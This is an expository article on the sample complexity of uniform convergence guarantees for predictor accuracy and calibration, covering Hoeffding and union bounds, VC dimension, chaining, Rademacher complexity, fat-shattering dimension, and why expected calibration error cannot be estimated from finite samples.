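# Sample Complexity of Uniform Accuracy and Calibration Guarantees

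## What the guarantee says

In statistics and machine learning, sample complexity is the number of observations a task requires before its result meets a stated standard of reliability. Here, an evaluator runs a predictive model on a limited sample of cases and records how often the model is right and how well its probabilities match what happens. Both figures should be close to what an unlimited supply of cases would give. Evaluators seldom measure only one model, and when they test hundreds on the same sample, all the figures must be close at the same time. Mathematicians call this property uniform convergence. Its study began with a theorem that Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli proved in 1933, which shows that a large enough sample closely approximates an entire probability distribution, whatever its shape.

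### Predictors, accuracy and calibration

A predictor is a function f that gives each input x a probability f(x) that a yes/no outcome y equals 1. For example, x might be a weather map, with y = 1 if it rains tomorrow. The predictor's accuracy is the fraction of cases in which f(x), rounded to 0 or 1, equals y.

Calibration concerns the probabilities before rounding, and weather forecasting is the standard example. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considered a long run of rain forecasts and picked out the days with a forecast near some value, say 30 percent. If rain falls on 30 percent of those days, and the same match holds at every other forecast value, the forecaster is well calibrated. Formally, E[y | f(x) = p] = p for every value p that the predictor outputs. Experienced forecasters come close to this, according to 1977 work by Murphy and Winkler that Dawid reports.

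Neither accuracy nor calibration implies the other. Suppose rain falls on 30 percent of the days in some town. A forecaster who announces 30 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated and 70 percent accurate, since 0.3 always rounds to "dry". A forecaster who instead announces 60 percent before every wet day and 40 percent before every dry one is perfectly accurate but poorly calibrated, because rain falls on all of the 60 percent days and none of the 40 percent days. More generally, as Simeone (2026) points out in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, any predictor that ignores its input and always outputs the overall frequency satisfies the calibration condition exactly, as do the true conditional probabilities. An evaluator therefore has to measure accuracy and calibration separately.

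### The statement and its quantifiers

The evaluator's sample S consists of n pairs (x, y), drawn independently from one distribution D. Independence is a real restriction. Rain on Tuesday makes rain on Wednesday more likely, so a week of consecutive forecasts is not a sample of this kind, whereas days that someone picks at random from a long archive are. (Dawid's definition avoids the issue by working with an infinite sequence of days and no assumption of constant conditions.)

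D also determines the "true" value of a measurement. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a system's performance on the fixed questions of a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance over the wider universe of similar questions. The guarantee concerns generalized accuracy, with the test questions as draws from that universe. Two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

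Two numbers set the standard of reliability. The tolerance ε is the largest estimation error that the evaluator will accept, and the confidence 1−δ is the probability with which the guarantee must hold. Write acc for accuracy and cal for some numerical measure of miscalibration, with the subscript S for the value on the sample and D for the true value. For a class F of predictors the guarantee reads:

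> For every distribution D, with probability at least 1−δ over a sample S of n independent draws from D, every predictor f in F satisfies |acc_S(f) − acc_D(f)| ≤ ε and |cal_S(f) − cal_D(f)| ≤ ε.

The order of the clauses matters. The distribution comes first, so n cannot depend on it and can be chosen without knowing the population. The probability comes before the predictors, so a favourable sample must give close estimates for all of them at once. If these two clauses were reversed, the guarantee would be much weaker. Each predictor would have its own 95 percent chance of a close estimate, but different samples could give poor estimates for different predictors, and up to 50 of 1,000 estimates could miss the tolerance on average.

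The stronger order is the useful one because people choose predictors after looking at data, for example by training them. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, prove a guarantee of this form for one measure of miscalibration, the smooth calibration error. They show that, with probability at least 1−δ over the training sample, the error on that sample is close to the true error for all f in the class. The bound therefore covers whichever predictor in the class the training procedure returns, even though that predictor depends on the same data used to estimate its error.

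The sample complexity n(ε, δ) is the smallest n for which the guarantee holds. Thompson (2025), in *How Much Data Is Enough?*, a paper on models that combine images and text, defines it jointly for performance and calibration. Thompson fixes an unknown distribution before defining a sufficient sample size, so the formula, read literally, would let the size vary with the distribution. The definition here follows Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), who state in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* that the size may depend on the class, the accuracy and the confidence, but must work for every distribution.

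The guarantee requires both accuracy and calibration, so n(ε, δ) is at least as large as the sample size that either needs alone. If no finite sample size were enough for some measure of calibration, none would be enough for the joint guarantee, even if accuracy needed few samples. This can happen with expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure, which averages the gap between the predicted probability and the true frequency given that prediction.

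### What "uniform" ranges over

For this guarantee, Thompson distinguishes the hypothesis class, which is the set of predictors under consideration, from the evaluation class, which is the set of quantities the evaluator measures on them, such as losses, accuracies and calibration errors. Uniform convergence is a property of the evaluation class. For accuracy, each predictor f contributes one function to the evaluation class, equal to 1 on the pairs (x, y) that f gets right and 0 elsewhere. If the evaluator also records each predictor's accuracy at each of ten hospitals, there are eleven quantities per predictor, but the hypothesis class stays the same.

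"Uniform" thus means "for all predictors and all measured quantities at once", not "for all inputs" or "for all patients". Thompson's formula takes its maximum over functions only, and for each function it still averages over the whole population. The introduction could suggest otherwise, because before giving the formula it explains "uniform" as control of the worst case across subjects, brain regions or clinical categories.

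An accuracy estimate can satisfy the guarantee and still hide a serious failure. Suppose that 2 percent of patients have a rare form of a disease, and that a predictor is wrong about all of them and right about everybody else. Its true accuracy is 98 percent. A sample accuracy of 97 percent satisfies the guarantee at ε = 0.05, and so does the 100 percent accuracy measured on a sample with no such patients. The guarantee covers the predictor's error on the rare group only if the evaluator includes that error in the evaluation class.

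The guarantee has to cover the error rate within the group. The fraction of all patients who both have the rare form and receive a wrong prediction is a simple average and easy to estimate, but it never exceeds 0.02, so an estimate with a tolerance of 0.05 is useless. The rate within the group depends only on the group's members. If estimating it takes 738 of them, a figure derived below, then random sampling has to reach about 36,900 patients to find that many on average. In *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020) therefore include a list of named subgroups in their definition and restrict the guarantee to those above a minimum share of the population. Without this minimum, the required sample size would grow without limit as subgroups became rarer.

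### One predictor, many predictors, a good predictor

Sample complexity can mean the number of samples needed to estimate the error of one predictor, to estimate the errors of all predictors in a class, or to find a predictor with small error. These numbers differ. As a running example, suppose an evaluator wants an estimate within five percentage points (ε = 0.05) at 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), first for one predictor and then for 1,000.

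Take one predictor, chosen before anyone draws the sample. Score each case 1 if the predictor is right and 0 if it is wrong. The scores are independent, they lie between 0 and 1, and their expected value is the true accuracy. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how far the average of such scores can stray:

> Pr(|acc_S(f) − acc_D(f)| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to at most δ and solving for n gives

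> n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

In the example, ln(2/δ) is ln 40, about 3.689, and 2ε² is 0.005. Dividing gives 737.8, so 738 samples suffice. The required sample size is proportional to 1/ε², so halving the tolerance ε quadruples it. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises it only from 738 to 1,060.

A sample of 738 is sufficient but not minimal. For a yes/no score, the exact minimum is hard to compute by hand because the chance of a large error depends on the unknown accuracy, which could be any number between 0 and 1. Chen (2007), in *Exact Computation of Minimum Sample Size for Estimation of Binomial Parameters*, proved that for each n the worst case always occurs at one of fewer than 2n + 4 listed values, so a computer can check them all and raise n until the requirement holds. For an error below 0.05 with more than 95 percent confidence, the minimum is 391 samples. The 738 from Hoeffding's inequality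 is nearly twice that, but the inequality gives a formula that can be solved by hand, applies to any score between 0 and 1, and extends easily to many predictors.

The extension uses the union bound, the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. With M predictors, the chance that any of the M estimates misses the tolerance is at most 2M·exp(−2nε²), and the same algebra gives

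> n ≥ ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²).

For M = 1,000 the logarithm is ln 40,000, about 10.597, and the result is 2,120 samples. All 1,000 predictors can share these samples, and the predictors' errors need not be independent of one another. A class a thousand times larger needs less than three times the data, and a million predictors would need only 3,501 samples. Alon and colleagues note in their introduction that the number of functions enters only logarithmically. The formula gives no finite number for an infinite class, such as all linear classifiers, so another measure of the class's size has to replace M.

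An evaluator who skips the correction can easily overestimate the accuracy of the predictor they choose. Suppose the outcomes are an even mix of 0 and 1, and each of the 1,000 predictors matches the outcome half of the time, independently of the others. On 738 samples, a single predictor's score has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and the best of the 1,000 scores is typically a little more than three standard deviations above the mean, near 56 percent. The evaluator is most likely to pick the predictor with that score, which is six points too high. On 2,120 samples, the best score is typically about 53.5 percent, which is within the tolerance.

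These figures cover accuracy alone. The simplest way to guarantee both accuracy and calibration is to split the failure probability δ equally between them, which raises the sample sizes needed for accuracy from 738 to 877 and from 2,120 to 2,258. Calibration needs a separate argument because calibration error is not in general an average of fixed per-case scores, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it directly.

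Finding a good predictor is a separate task, but uniform accuracy estimates are enough to do it. If every estimate is within ε of the true accuracy, the predictor with the highest sample accuracy has a true accuracy within 2ε of the best in the class. Its true accuracy is at most ε below its sample accuracy, which is at least the best predictor's sample accuracy, and that is at most ε below the best predictor's true accuracy. With 2,120 samples, the chosen predictor is within ten percentage points of the best. To get within five, the evaluator needs ε = 0.025, which takes 8,478 samples. This guarantee is relative to the class, so if all 1,000 predictors are poor, the chosen one will be poor too. Shabat and colleagues stress the same limit for calibration, where uniform convergence makes the measured and true errors similar but doesn't make either of them small.

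For calibration the two tasks differ even more, since one can find a calibrated predictor without estimating the calibration of any other. One can take 738 samples, compute the fraction of positive outcomes, and output that fraction for every input. By Hoeffding's inequality, it lies within 0.05 of the true frequency with 95 percent confidence, and since the predictor has only one output value, that difference is its calibration error. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses this constant predictor to explain why calibration without subgroups takes only on the order of 1/ε² samples, as many as estimating a mean. The predictor is no more accurate than a weather forecast that gives the long-run average every day.

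## How accuracy estimates converge over a class

The union bound gives no finite sample size for an infinite class, and even a single forecaster can generate such a class. Suppose the forecaster gives each day a probability f(x) of rain, and a town issues a rain warning whenever f(x) is at least some cut-off t. Each of the infinitely many values of t between 0 and 1 gives a warning rule with its own accuracy. On a sample of n days, however, the rules can produce at most n + 1 different patterns of warnings. If the days are sorted from the lowest forecast to the highest, every rule warns on all days after some point in the list and on none before it, and that point can fall in only n + 1 places.

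*On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) bases a general theorem on this kind of counting. A labeling is the list of 0s and 1s that a rule assigns to the sampled cases. Their growth function, written m(n) here, is the largest number of different labelings that a class can produce on any n cases. For the warning rules, m(n) = n + 1, out of 2ⁿ possible labelings.

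Replacing M with n + 1 in the union bound is invalid. Cut-offs of 0.31 and 0.32 produce the same labeling if no sampled forecast lies between them, but their true accuracies may differ. Hoeffding's inequality also requires a rule fixed before sampling, and the list of labelings depends on the sample.

### Ghost samples and random signs

To remove the true accuracies from the problem, imagine a second sample of n cases, independent of the first. Statisticians call it a ghost sample because nobody ever collects it. Suppose that some rule's accuracy on the real sample is more than ε away from its true accuracy. The ghost sample played no part in singling out this rule, so the rule's ghost accuracy is probably close to the truth. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits large deviations by means of the variance, it lies within ε/2 of the truth with probability at least one half once n ≥ 2/ε².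 When it does, the two samples disagree about the rule by more than ε/2. Therefore

> Pr(some estimate misses by more than ε) ≤ 2·Pr(the two samples disagree by more than ε/2 on some rule).

The right-hand side involves only 2n cases, on which the class has at most m(2n) labelings.

The labelings still depend on the cases, so we introduce random signs that remain random once the cases are fixed. All 2n cases are independent draws from one distribution, so swapping the i-th real case with the i-th ghost case changes no probabilities. We can therefore toss a fair coin for each i and swap the pair on tails. If we then hold the 2n cases fixed, the labelings are fixed too, and only the coins vary. For one labeling, the difference between the two accuracies is an average of n terms σᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where aᵢ and bᵢ are the rule's scores (1 for right, 0 for wrong) on the i-th real and ghost case, and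 σᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the coin. These terms are independent, have mean zero and lie between −1 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality their average exceeds ε/2 in absolute value with probability at most 2·exp(−nε²/8).

The labelings no longer depend on anything random, so the union bound over all m(2n) of them is legitimate. Together with the factor of 2 from the ghost sample, it gives the Vapnik–Chervonenkis theorem:

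> Pr(some estimate misses by more than ε) ≤ 4·m(2n)·exp(−nε²/8), for n ≥ 2/ε².

Vapnik and Chervonenkis averaged over every ordering of the 2n cases instead of tossing coins. The coin-tossing version is a standard lemma in later work, such as *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension* (Colomboni, Esposito and Paudice, 2023).

### Shattering and VC dimension

The theorem is useful only if m(2n) grows more slowly than the exponential term shrinks. A class shatters a set of k points if it produces all 2ᵏ labelings of them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters.

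The warning rules have VC dimension 1. Some cut-offs trigger a warning on a given day and others do not, so the class shatters one point. Given two days, no cut-off triggers a warning only on the day with the lower forecast, so the class never shatters two points. Rules that output 1 when a number lies in an interval [a, b] have VC dimension 2. An interval can contain both of two points, either one alone, or neither, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one.

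*Lecture Notes 8*, a handout from a statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University, lists other cases. Linear classifiers on k measurements have VC dimension k + 1. A finite class of M rules has VC dimension at most log₂ M, so at most 9 for the running example of 1,000 predictors. Convex polygons in the plane have infinite VC dimension because, for any set of points on a circle, the polygon whose corners are a chosen subset contains those points and none of the others.

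Sauer's lemma connects the dimension to the growth function. If the VC dimension is d, then

> m(r) ≤ C(r,0) + C(r,1) + … + C(r,d) ≤ (er/d)ᵈ for r ≥ d,

where C(r,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from r, and e is about 2.718. With d = 2 and r = 3 the sum is 7, which matches the intervals, where one labeling out of eight is missing. With d = 2 and r = 100 it is 5,051, while the number of conceivable labelings is about 10³⁰.

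The proof is by induction on the number of points. With the last of r points set aside, some labelings of the remaining r − 1 points extend to it in only one way, and others extend in both. If there are a of the former and b of the latter, the class has a + b labelings on r − 1 points and a + 2b on all r. By induction, a + b obeys the bound for r − 1 points and dimension d. The b labelings that extend both ways cannot shatter any d points, because the class would then shatter those points together with the last one, and d + 1 shattered points would exceed its dimension. So b obeys the bound for r − 1 points and dimension d − 1. By Pascal's rule, the two bounds add up to the bound for r points and dimension d. Vapnik and Chervonenkis used this split, but their bound has an exponent one larger than necessary, which gives r² + 1 for the warning rules, whose true count is r + 1.

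A class of infinite VC dimension has m(r) = 2ʳ for every r, which makes the bound useless, and no better proof could fix this. One example is the class of all yes/no functions on an interval over which inputs are spread evenly. For any sample, this class contains a function that is right on every sampled point and wrong everywhere else, so its sample accuracy is 100 percent and its true accuracy is zero.

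For the warning rules at ε = δ = 0.05, the theorem requires 4(2n + 1)·exp(−n/3200) ≤ 0.05. The smallest such n is 50,923, about 24 times the 2,120 samples that suffice for 1,000 separate predictors.

### Every threshold at once

A sharper tool exists for thresholds. Write F_D(t) for the true share of cases with a value of at most t, and F_S(t) for the share in the sample. In 1956 Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz bounded the largest gap between the two curves, but left a constant in their inequality unspecified. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, found its best possible value:

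> Pr(the largest gap |F_S(t) − F_D(t)| over all t exceeds ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

The right-hand side is the same as in Hoeffding's inequality for a single predictor, so at ε = δ = 0.05 the bound again gives 738 samples. This is close to the true minimum for covering every threshold, which is a little under twice the minimum of 391 for one predictor.

Massart's proof is long and technical. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) gives a much shorter one and removes a restriction on the failure probability in the one-sided version. *An Elementary Proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart Inequality* (Le Boudec, 2026) replaces Reeve's continuous-time argument with a simpler one in discrete steps.

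The inequality concerns the share of cases on one side of a threshold. If the town wants to know what fraction of wet days each cut-off would catch, 738 randomly chosen wet days are enough for all cut-offs at once. Estimating accuracy takes more samples, because a warning rule's accuracy is the sum of two shares, the days that are wet with a forecast of at least t and the days that are dry with a forecast below t. The inequality applies to each share separately. Allowing each an error of 0.025 and a failure probability of 0.025 gives n ≥ ln(80)/(2 × 0.025²), or 3,506 samples. That is about a fifteenth of the 50,923 from the general theorem, so most of the larger figure is due to the generality of the proof.

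### The logarithm and how chaining removes it

For a class of VC dimension d, putting Sauer's lemma into the theorem and solving for n gives

> n ≥ (8/ε²)·(d·ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)).

The sample size n appears on both sides of the inequality. Since n/d is at least a constant times 1/ε², the logarithm on the right contributes a factor of about log(1/ε), and the classical bound is (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² up to a constant factor. Linear classifiers on nine measurements have d = 10, so the inequality requires about 408,000 samples at ε = δ = 0.05. Halving ε to 0.025 raises this to about 1.82 million, or 4.5 times as many. Under the formula for a finite class, the increase would be exactly fourfold.

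The extra factor comes from the union bound in the proof, which adds up the failure probabilities of all the labelings as if the failures never overlapped. Two rules that differ on one case in a thousand usually have nearly the same accuracy on a sample, so when one estimate is badly wrong, the other almost always is too. According to Alon and colleagues, the sharp order is (d + log(1/δ))/ε², which rests on work by Richard Dudley, David Haussler and Michel Talagrand between 1978 and 1995.

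Covering numbers use this overlap. Each rule corresponds to a list of n scores, and the distance between two lists is the root-mean-square difference of their entries, so lists that differ on a quarter of the cases are at distance 1/2. The covering number at radius r is the smallest number of representatives needed for every list to lie within r of one of them. Haussler proved in 1995 that a class of VC dimension d needs at most (C/r²)ᵈ representatives for some constant C, however large n is.

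Chaining applies such covers at many radii. It starts with one crude representative for the whole class, then chooses representatives at radius 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each list is then the starting point plus a chain of ever smaller corrections. At step i the corrections have size of order 2⁻ⁱ, and the logarithm of their number is of order d·i. By Massart's lemma, if the entries of N lists of root-mean-square size at most r are multiplied by random signs, the expected value of the largest average is at most r·√(2·ln N / n). Step i therefore contributes an error of order 2⁻ⁱ·√(d·i/n). The sum of 2⁻ⁱ·√i over all i is about 1.35, so the total is of order √(d/n). The logarithm disappears because there are few large corrections and many small ones, whereas the plain union bound counts all the labelings at full size. The constant in the final bound is unspecified, so the sharp order does not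 give a sample size for the running example.

No proof can improve on this order. Suppose a class shatters d points, cases fall evenly among them, and every outcome is a fair coin flip, so each predictor is 50 percent accurate. For any sample, the class contains the predictor that outputs the majority outcome at each point, and its sample accuracy is typically about 0.5 + 0.4·√(d/n). The excess over 0.5 falls below ε only when n is at least of order d/ε². For example, when d = 10 and n is about 640, the excess is five percentage points, so the guarantee at ε = 0.05 needs more data than that. The log(1/δ)/ε² term is necessary even for a single predictor.

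Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Lecture 5*, states the same lower bound, (d + log(1/δ))/ε², for finding a nearly best predictor. Uniform estimates are enough to find one, so they need at least as many samples. When some predictor in the class makes no errors, the lower bound for finding a good one drops to order (d + log(1/δ))/ε.

### Rademacher complexity

The largest random-sign average in the chaining argument is itself a measure of a class's size. For a class G of score functions g and a sample of n cases zᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ), the empirical Rademacher complexity is

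> Rad = E[ max over g in G of (1/n)·(σ₁g(z₁) + … + σₙg(zₙ)) ],

where the σᵢ are independent fair signs and the expectation is over the signs only. (For an infinite class the maximum is a supremum.) It measures how well the class can match pure noise. A single function gives zero, because the signs average out. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample gives 1.

Averaging over samples as well gives the class's Rademacher complexity Rₙ, which depends on the distribution. The ghost-sample argument shows that the expected worst error, in either direction, is at most 2Rₙ. McDiarmid's inequality then limits how far the actual worst error can stray from its expectation, since replacing one case changes it only slightly. If every score lies between −b and b, then with probability at least 1−δ

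> |sample average of g − true average of g| ≤ 2Rₙ + b·√(2·ln(2/δ)/n) for every g in the class.

*Lecture Notes 8* derives this bound with an absolute value inside the definition of Rₙ. The bound also holds without the absolute value, which follows from applying the one-sided argument to the scores and then to their negatives. For accuracy, a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1. Accuracy is then (1 + average score)/2, so the error in the accuracy estimate is at most Rₙ + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). For one predictor, Rₙ is zero and the formula gives 738 samples, the same as Hoeffding's inequality.

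Unlike the VC dimension, Rₙ depends on where the data fall. For 1,000 weather stations, the class of all rules that make one fixed prediction per station has VC dimension 1,000. If 10,000 sampled days come evenly from all the stations, each station supplies about ten, and Rₙ is about 0.25. Accuracy estimates are then guaranteed to within about 26 percentage points. If all the days come from ten of the stations, Rₙ falls to about 0.025 and the guaranteed error to about 4 points, which meets the tolerance of 0.05.

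An evaluator can estimate the complexity from the sample by drawing random signs and finding the rule that matches them best. Krishnamurthy gives a version of the bound that uses this estimate and has a larger second term, and notes that this version can be far smaller than the worst-case VC bound. The best match can be hard to compute for a complicated class.

Because Rademacher complexity depends on the distribution, a guarantee that covers every distribution needs n large enough for the least favourable one. For yes/no classes, that n again depends on the VC dimension. Rademacher complexity helps when a sample or some knowledge of the population is available. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had already proved that, under a given distribution, estimates converge uniformly if and only if the expected logarithm of the number of labelings on n cases, divided by n, tends to zero. A class of infinite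 VC dimension can satisfy this condition, for instance when the distribution is supported on finitely many points.

Rademacher complexity also applies to scores that are not yes/no. Krishnamurthy shows that linear functions have Rademacher complexity at most 1/√n when the input and the weight vector each have length at most 1, regardless of the number of measurements in the input. The VC dimension of linear classifiers, by contrast, grows with the number of measurements.

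### Real-valued losses

Many evaluations score probabilities directly, for instance by the squared error (f(x) − y)², which can take any value between 0 and 1 and is small when a forecast is confident and correct. If the loss changes at most ρ times as fast as the prediction, the Rademacher complexity of the scores is at most ρ times that of the predictors, a result Krishnamurthy calls the contraction lemma. For squared error on probabilities, ρ is 2.

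A counterpart of VC dimension for real-valued functions has to ignore tiny differences, since otherwise functions that barely vary could shatter any number of points. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ, which Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire brought into learning theory, is the largest number of points x₁, …, x_d for which there are fixed levels r₁, …, r_d with the following property. For every way of marking the points high or low, some function in the class satisfies

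> f(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ + γ/2 at each high point, and f(xᵢ) ≤ rᵢ − γ/2 at each low point.

For functions that take only the values 0 and 1, the fat-shattering dimension equals the VC dimension at any scale up to 1. Colomboni and colleagues use a gap of γ on each side of the threshold, so their scale is half of the one here.

One example is the class of functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] that never change faster than their input. If the class can produce both high–low and low–high on two neighbouring points, some function in it must change by at least γ between them, so the points must be at least γ apart. The dimension is 11 at γ = 0.1 and 101 at γ = 0.01, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 0.

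Knowing the dimension only at scale γ is not enough, in general, to guarantee an error below γ. The class of all functions with values strictly between 0 and γ is a counterexample. No two of these functions differ by γ at any point, so the dimension at scale γ is zero. Yet for any sample, the class contains a function that is almost 0 on the sampled inputs and almost γ everywhere else. If every individual input has probability zero, this function's sample average and true average differ by nearly γ, however large n is. The natural target is therefore an error of γ + ε, where more data can shrink ε but not γ.

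In the 1990s, mathematicians established that a bounded class has uniform convergence exactly when its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every positive scale. Their bounds guaranteed error only up to a constant multiple of the scale γ and needed extra logarithmic factors in the sample size. Colomboni and colleagues removed the logarithms in 2023, but the error was still an unspecified constant times γ. In May 2026, *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*, by Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, reduced the error to exactly γ + ε, with logarithms remaining in the sample size. It also proved that uniform convergence down to error γ is possible exactly when the dimension is finite at every scale above γ. This is also exactly the condition under which an algorithm can come within γ/2 of the best function in the class, measured by average absolute error.

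In October 2026 Alon and colleagues obtained the best rate and the best scale together. For functions with values between −1 and 1 and fat-shattering dimension d at scale γ, a sample of order

> (d + log(1/δ))/ε²

puts every sample average within γ + ε of its true value, with probability at least 1−δ. This is the rate for yes/no functions.

The proof has to avoid a loss that ordinary chaining incurs. Knowing the dimension at scale γ gives useful covers only at radii above γ/2, and the usual chaining bound would turn that remaining γ/2 into an error of 4γ, counting the doubling from the ghost sample. The correction between two successive representatives of a function can be as large as the sum of their covers' radii. If the radii shrank to zero, the corrections would too, but here the radii shrink only to γ/2, so every correction could be about as large as γ.

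Alon and colleagues choose each new representative based on the previous one. Suppose a function lies in a ball of radius R around the old representative and in a ball of smaller radius r around a new one. The overlap of these balls fits inside a ball of radius r centred within √(R² − r²) of the old representative. This distance goes to zero as R and r approach each other, even if both stay large. The corrections then shrink, and the leading error falls from 4γ to γ. Alon and colleagues credit ChatGPT with this geometric lemma.

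To prove a matching lower bound, they take a yes/no class that is hard to estimate, scale it down slightly, and add a term that can vary freely by just under γ, as in the example above. The added term leaves the dimension at scale γ unchanged but contributes an error of γ, in addition to the usual error from the yes/no part. So no bound that uses only the dimension at scale γ can have a better order.

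The constant in front of γ affects the sample size because it sets the scale at which one has to measure the dimension. For the slowly changing functions, splitting a total tolerance of 0.05 equally between γ and ε gives γ = 0.025, where the dimension is 41. If the guarantee is 4γ + ε instead, splitting the tolerance equally between 4γ and ε gives γ = 0.00625, where the dimension is 161, and the part of the bound that depends on d is nearly four times as large. Because the dimension of this class is known at every scale, chaining through all the scales improves on both bounds and gives a sample size of order (1 + log(1/δ))/ε², with no dimension term.

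## Why expected calibration error resists the guarantee

Unlike accuracy, expected calibration error is not an average of per-case scores. Its formula is

> ECE(f) = E| E[y | f(x)] − f(x) |,

and the expectation inside the absolute value is the true frequency of positive outcomes among all cases with the same prediction. A single day with a 30 percent forecast has no calibration error of its own, because the error belongs to the whole group of 30 percent days. If a forecaster rounds to multiples of ten, a sample contains many days for each forecast, and the evaluator can compare each group's frequency with its forecast. But a model that outputs 0.3017 on one day and 0.3018 on the next may never repeat a value, which leaves one outcome per group.

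### Calibration error as a maximum over weights

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, prove a formula for ECE that avoids the inner expectation:

> ECE(f) = max over b of E[ b(f(x))·(y − f(x)) ],

where b ranges over all functions from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. Betting gives one way to read it. Suppose that a ticket costs f(x) and pays 1 if it rains. Someone who buys b tickets, or sells them if b is negative, gains b·(y − f(x)). ECE is then the largest average gain available to a bettor who sees only the forecast and trades at most one ticket a day.

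To prove this, let r(p) = E[y | f(x) = p] − p be the gap at prediction p. All cases with prediction p get the same weight b(p), so their average contribution is b(p)·r(p). This is at most |r(p)|, because b(p) lies between −1 and 1, and it equals |r(p)| when b(p) is the sign of r(p). The best strategy is therefore to buy where rain is more frequent than forecast and sell where it is less frequent. Its average gain is E|r(f(x))|, which is the ECE.

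Replacing the set of all bounded functions by a smaller class W gives the weighted calibration error,

> wCE(f) = max over w in W of E[ w(f(x))·(y − f(x)) ].

For a fixed w, the expression inside is an ordinary average of per-case scores between −1 and 1, so the tools for accuracy apply to it. They also cover the maximum. Let Δ be the largest difference, over all w in W, between the sample average and the true average. If w* attains the maximum on the sample, then its sample average is at most Δ above its true average, which is at most the true maximum. The same argument with sample and truth exchanged gives the other direction, so

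> |wCE_S(f) − wCE_D(f)| ≤ Δ.

Estimating the calibration error of even one fixed predictor is thus a uniform convergence problem, with one function in the evaluation class for each weight in W. Whether a finite sample suffices depends on the size of W. Smooth and cutoff calibration errors, covered in the next section, use classes small enough for a finite sample to suffice.

The class of all bounded functions is too large for the guarantee. Given any set of distinct predictions, it contains a function that takes the values +1 and −1 on them in any chosen pattern, so its VC dimension is infinite. On a sample without repeated predictions, the best b matches the sign of every y − f(x), like a bettor who already knows each day's weather, and the sample maximum is the average of |y − f(x)|. Consider a perfectly calibrated predictor whose outputs are spread evenly over [0, 1]. At prediction p,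 the average of |y − p| is 2p(1−p), and the average of that over all p is 1/3. As the sample grows, the natural estimate of ECE therefore converges to 1/3, even though the true value is zero.

### Why no sample size is enough

A better estimator cannot fix this. Take N equally likely inputs, and let f give each one a different value very close to 1/2. In one world, every outcome is a fresh flip of a fair coin, so f is almost perfectly calibrated. In another, a single fair coin flip fixed each input's outcome in advance, so every prediction is wrong by about 1/2 and the ECE is about 1/2. As long as no input appears twice in the sample, the outcomes are independent fair coin flips in both worlds. With n samples, the chance of a repeated input is at most n(n−1)/(2N), which is under 5 percent for 300 samples and a million inputs. No estimator can then be within 0.05 of the true ECE with 95 percent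 probability in both worlds.

The required sample size is therefore at least of order √N, where N is the number of possible inputs. Gopalan and Hu state this lower bound for ECE. Repeated inputs distinguish the two worlds, because their labels always agree in the second world but only half of the time in the first. If the inputs form a continuum, however, repeats never occur.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, turn this into a general theorem about upper bounds on ECE. Suppose that a procedure computes a number U from n samples, and that U is at least ECE(f) with probability at least 1−δ, whatever the distribution. Then:

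> For every distribution under which no single value of f(x) has positive probability, U ≥ E|y − f(x)| with probability at least 1−δ.

The proof replaces the population D with a pool of M cases drawn from D, where M is very large. All predictions in the pool are distinct, so each has a single outcome, and the pool's ECE is the average of |y − f(x)| over its members, which is close to E|y − f(x)| for large M. The procedure works for every distribution, including the pool, so U must be at least that large when the samples come from the pool. But n draws from the pool look exactly like n draws from D unless some member is drawn twice. For n = 1,000 and a pool of a billion, the chance of that is about one in 2,000, and it approaches zero as M grows. So U must be just as large when the samples come from D.

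If some estimate were within 0.05 of the ECE with 95 percent confidence, then the estimate plus 0.05 would be a valid U. By the theorem, U would have to be at least 1/3 for the calibrated predictor with evenly spread outputs, and the estimate at least 0.28, in 95 percent of samples. But the true ECE is zero, so the estimate would also have to be at most 0.05 in 95 percent of samples. No estimate can meet both conditions, so n(0.05, 0.05) is infinite for ECE, even for one predictor. The sample size for the joint guarantee on accuracy and calibration is therefore also infinite if ECE is the calibration measure.

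Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, adapt the result to squared ECE, E[(E[y | f(x)] − f(x))²]. If the outputs of f cover some interval around a value c, then for any estimator and any sample size n there is a distribution under which the average estimate differs from the true value by at least c(1−c)/2, which is 0.125 when c = 1/2.

The bound E|y − f(x)| is easy to reach. It is an average of per-case scores between 0 and 1, so 600 samples are enough to bound it from above with a margin of 0.05. It is also never smaller than the ECE, so an evaluator can certify a low ECE when the bound is small. This happens only when the predictions are close to the actual outcomes, as with forecasts near 0 for an event that almost never happens. The best certificate that works for every distribution is nearly useless for a calibrated predictor of something uncertain,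 such as rain.

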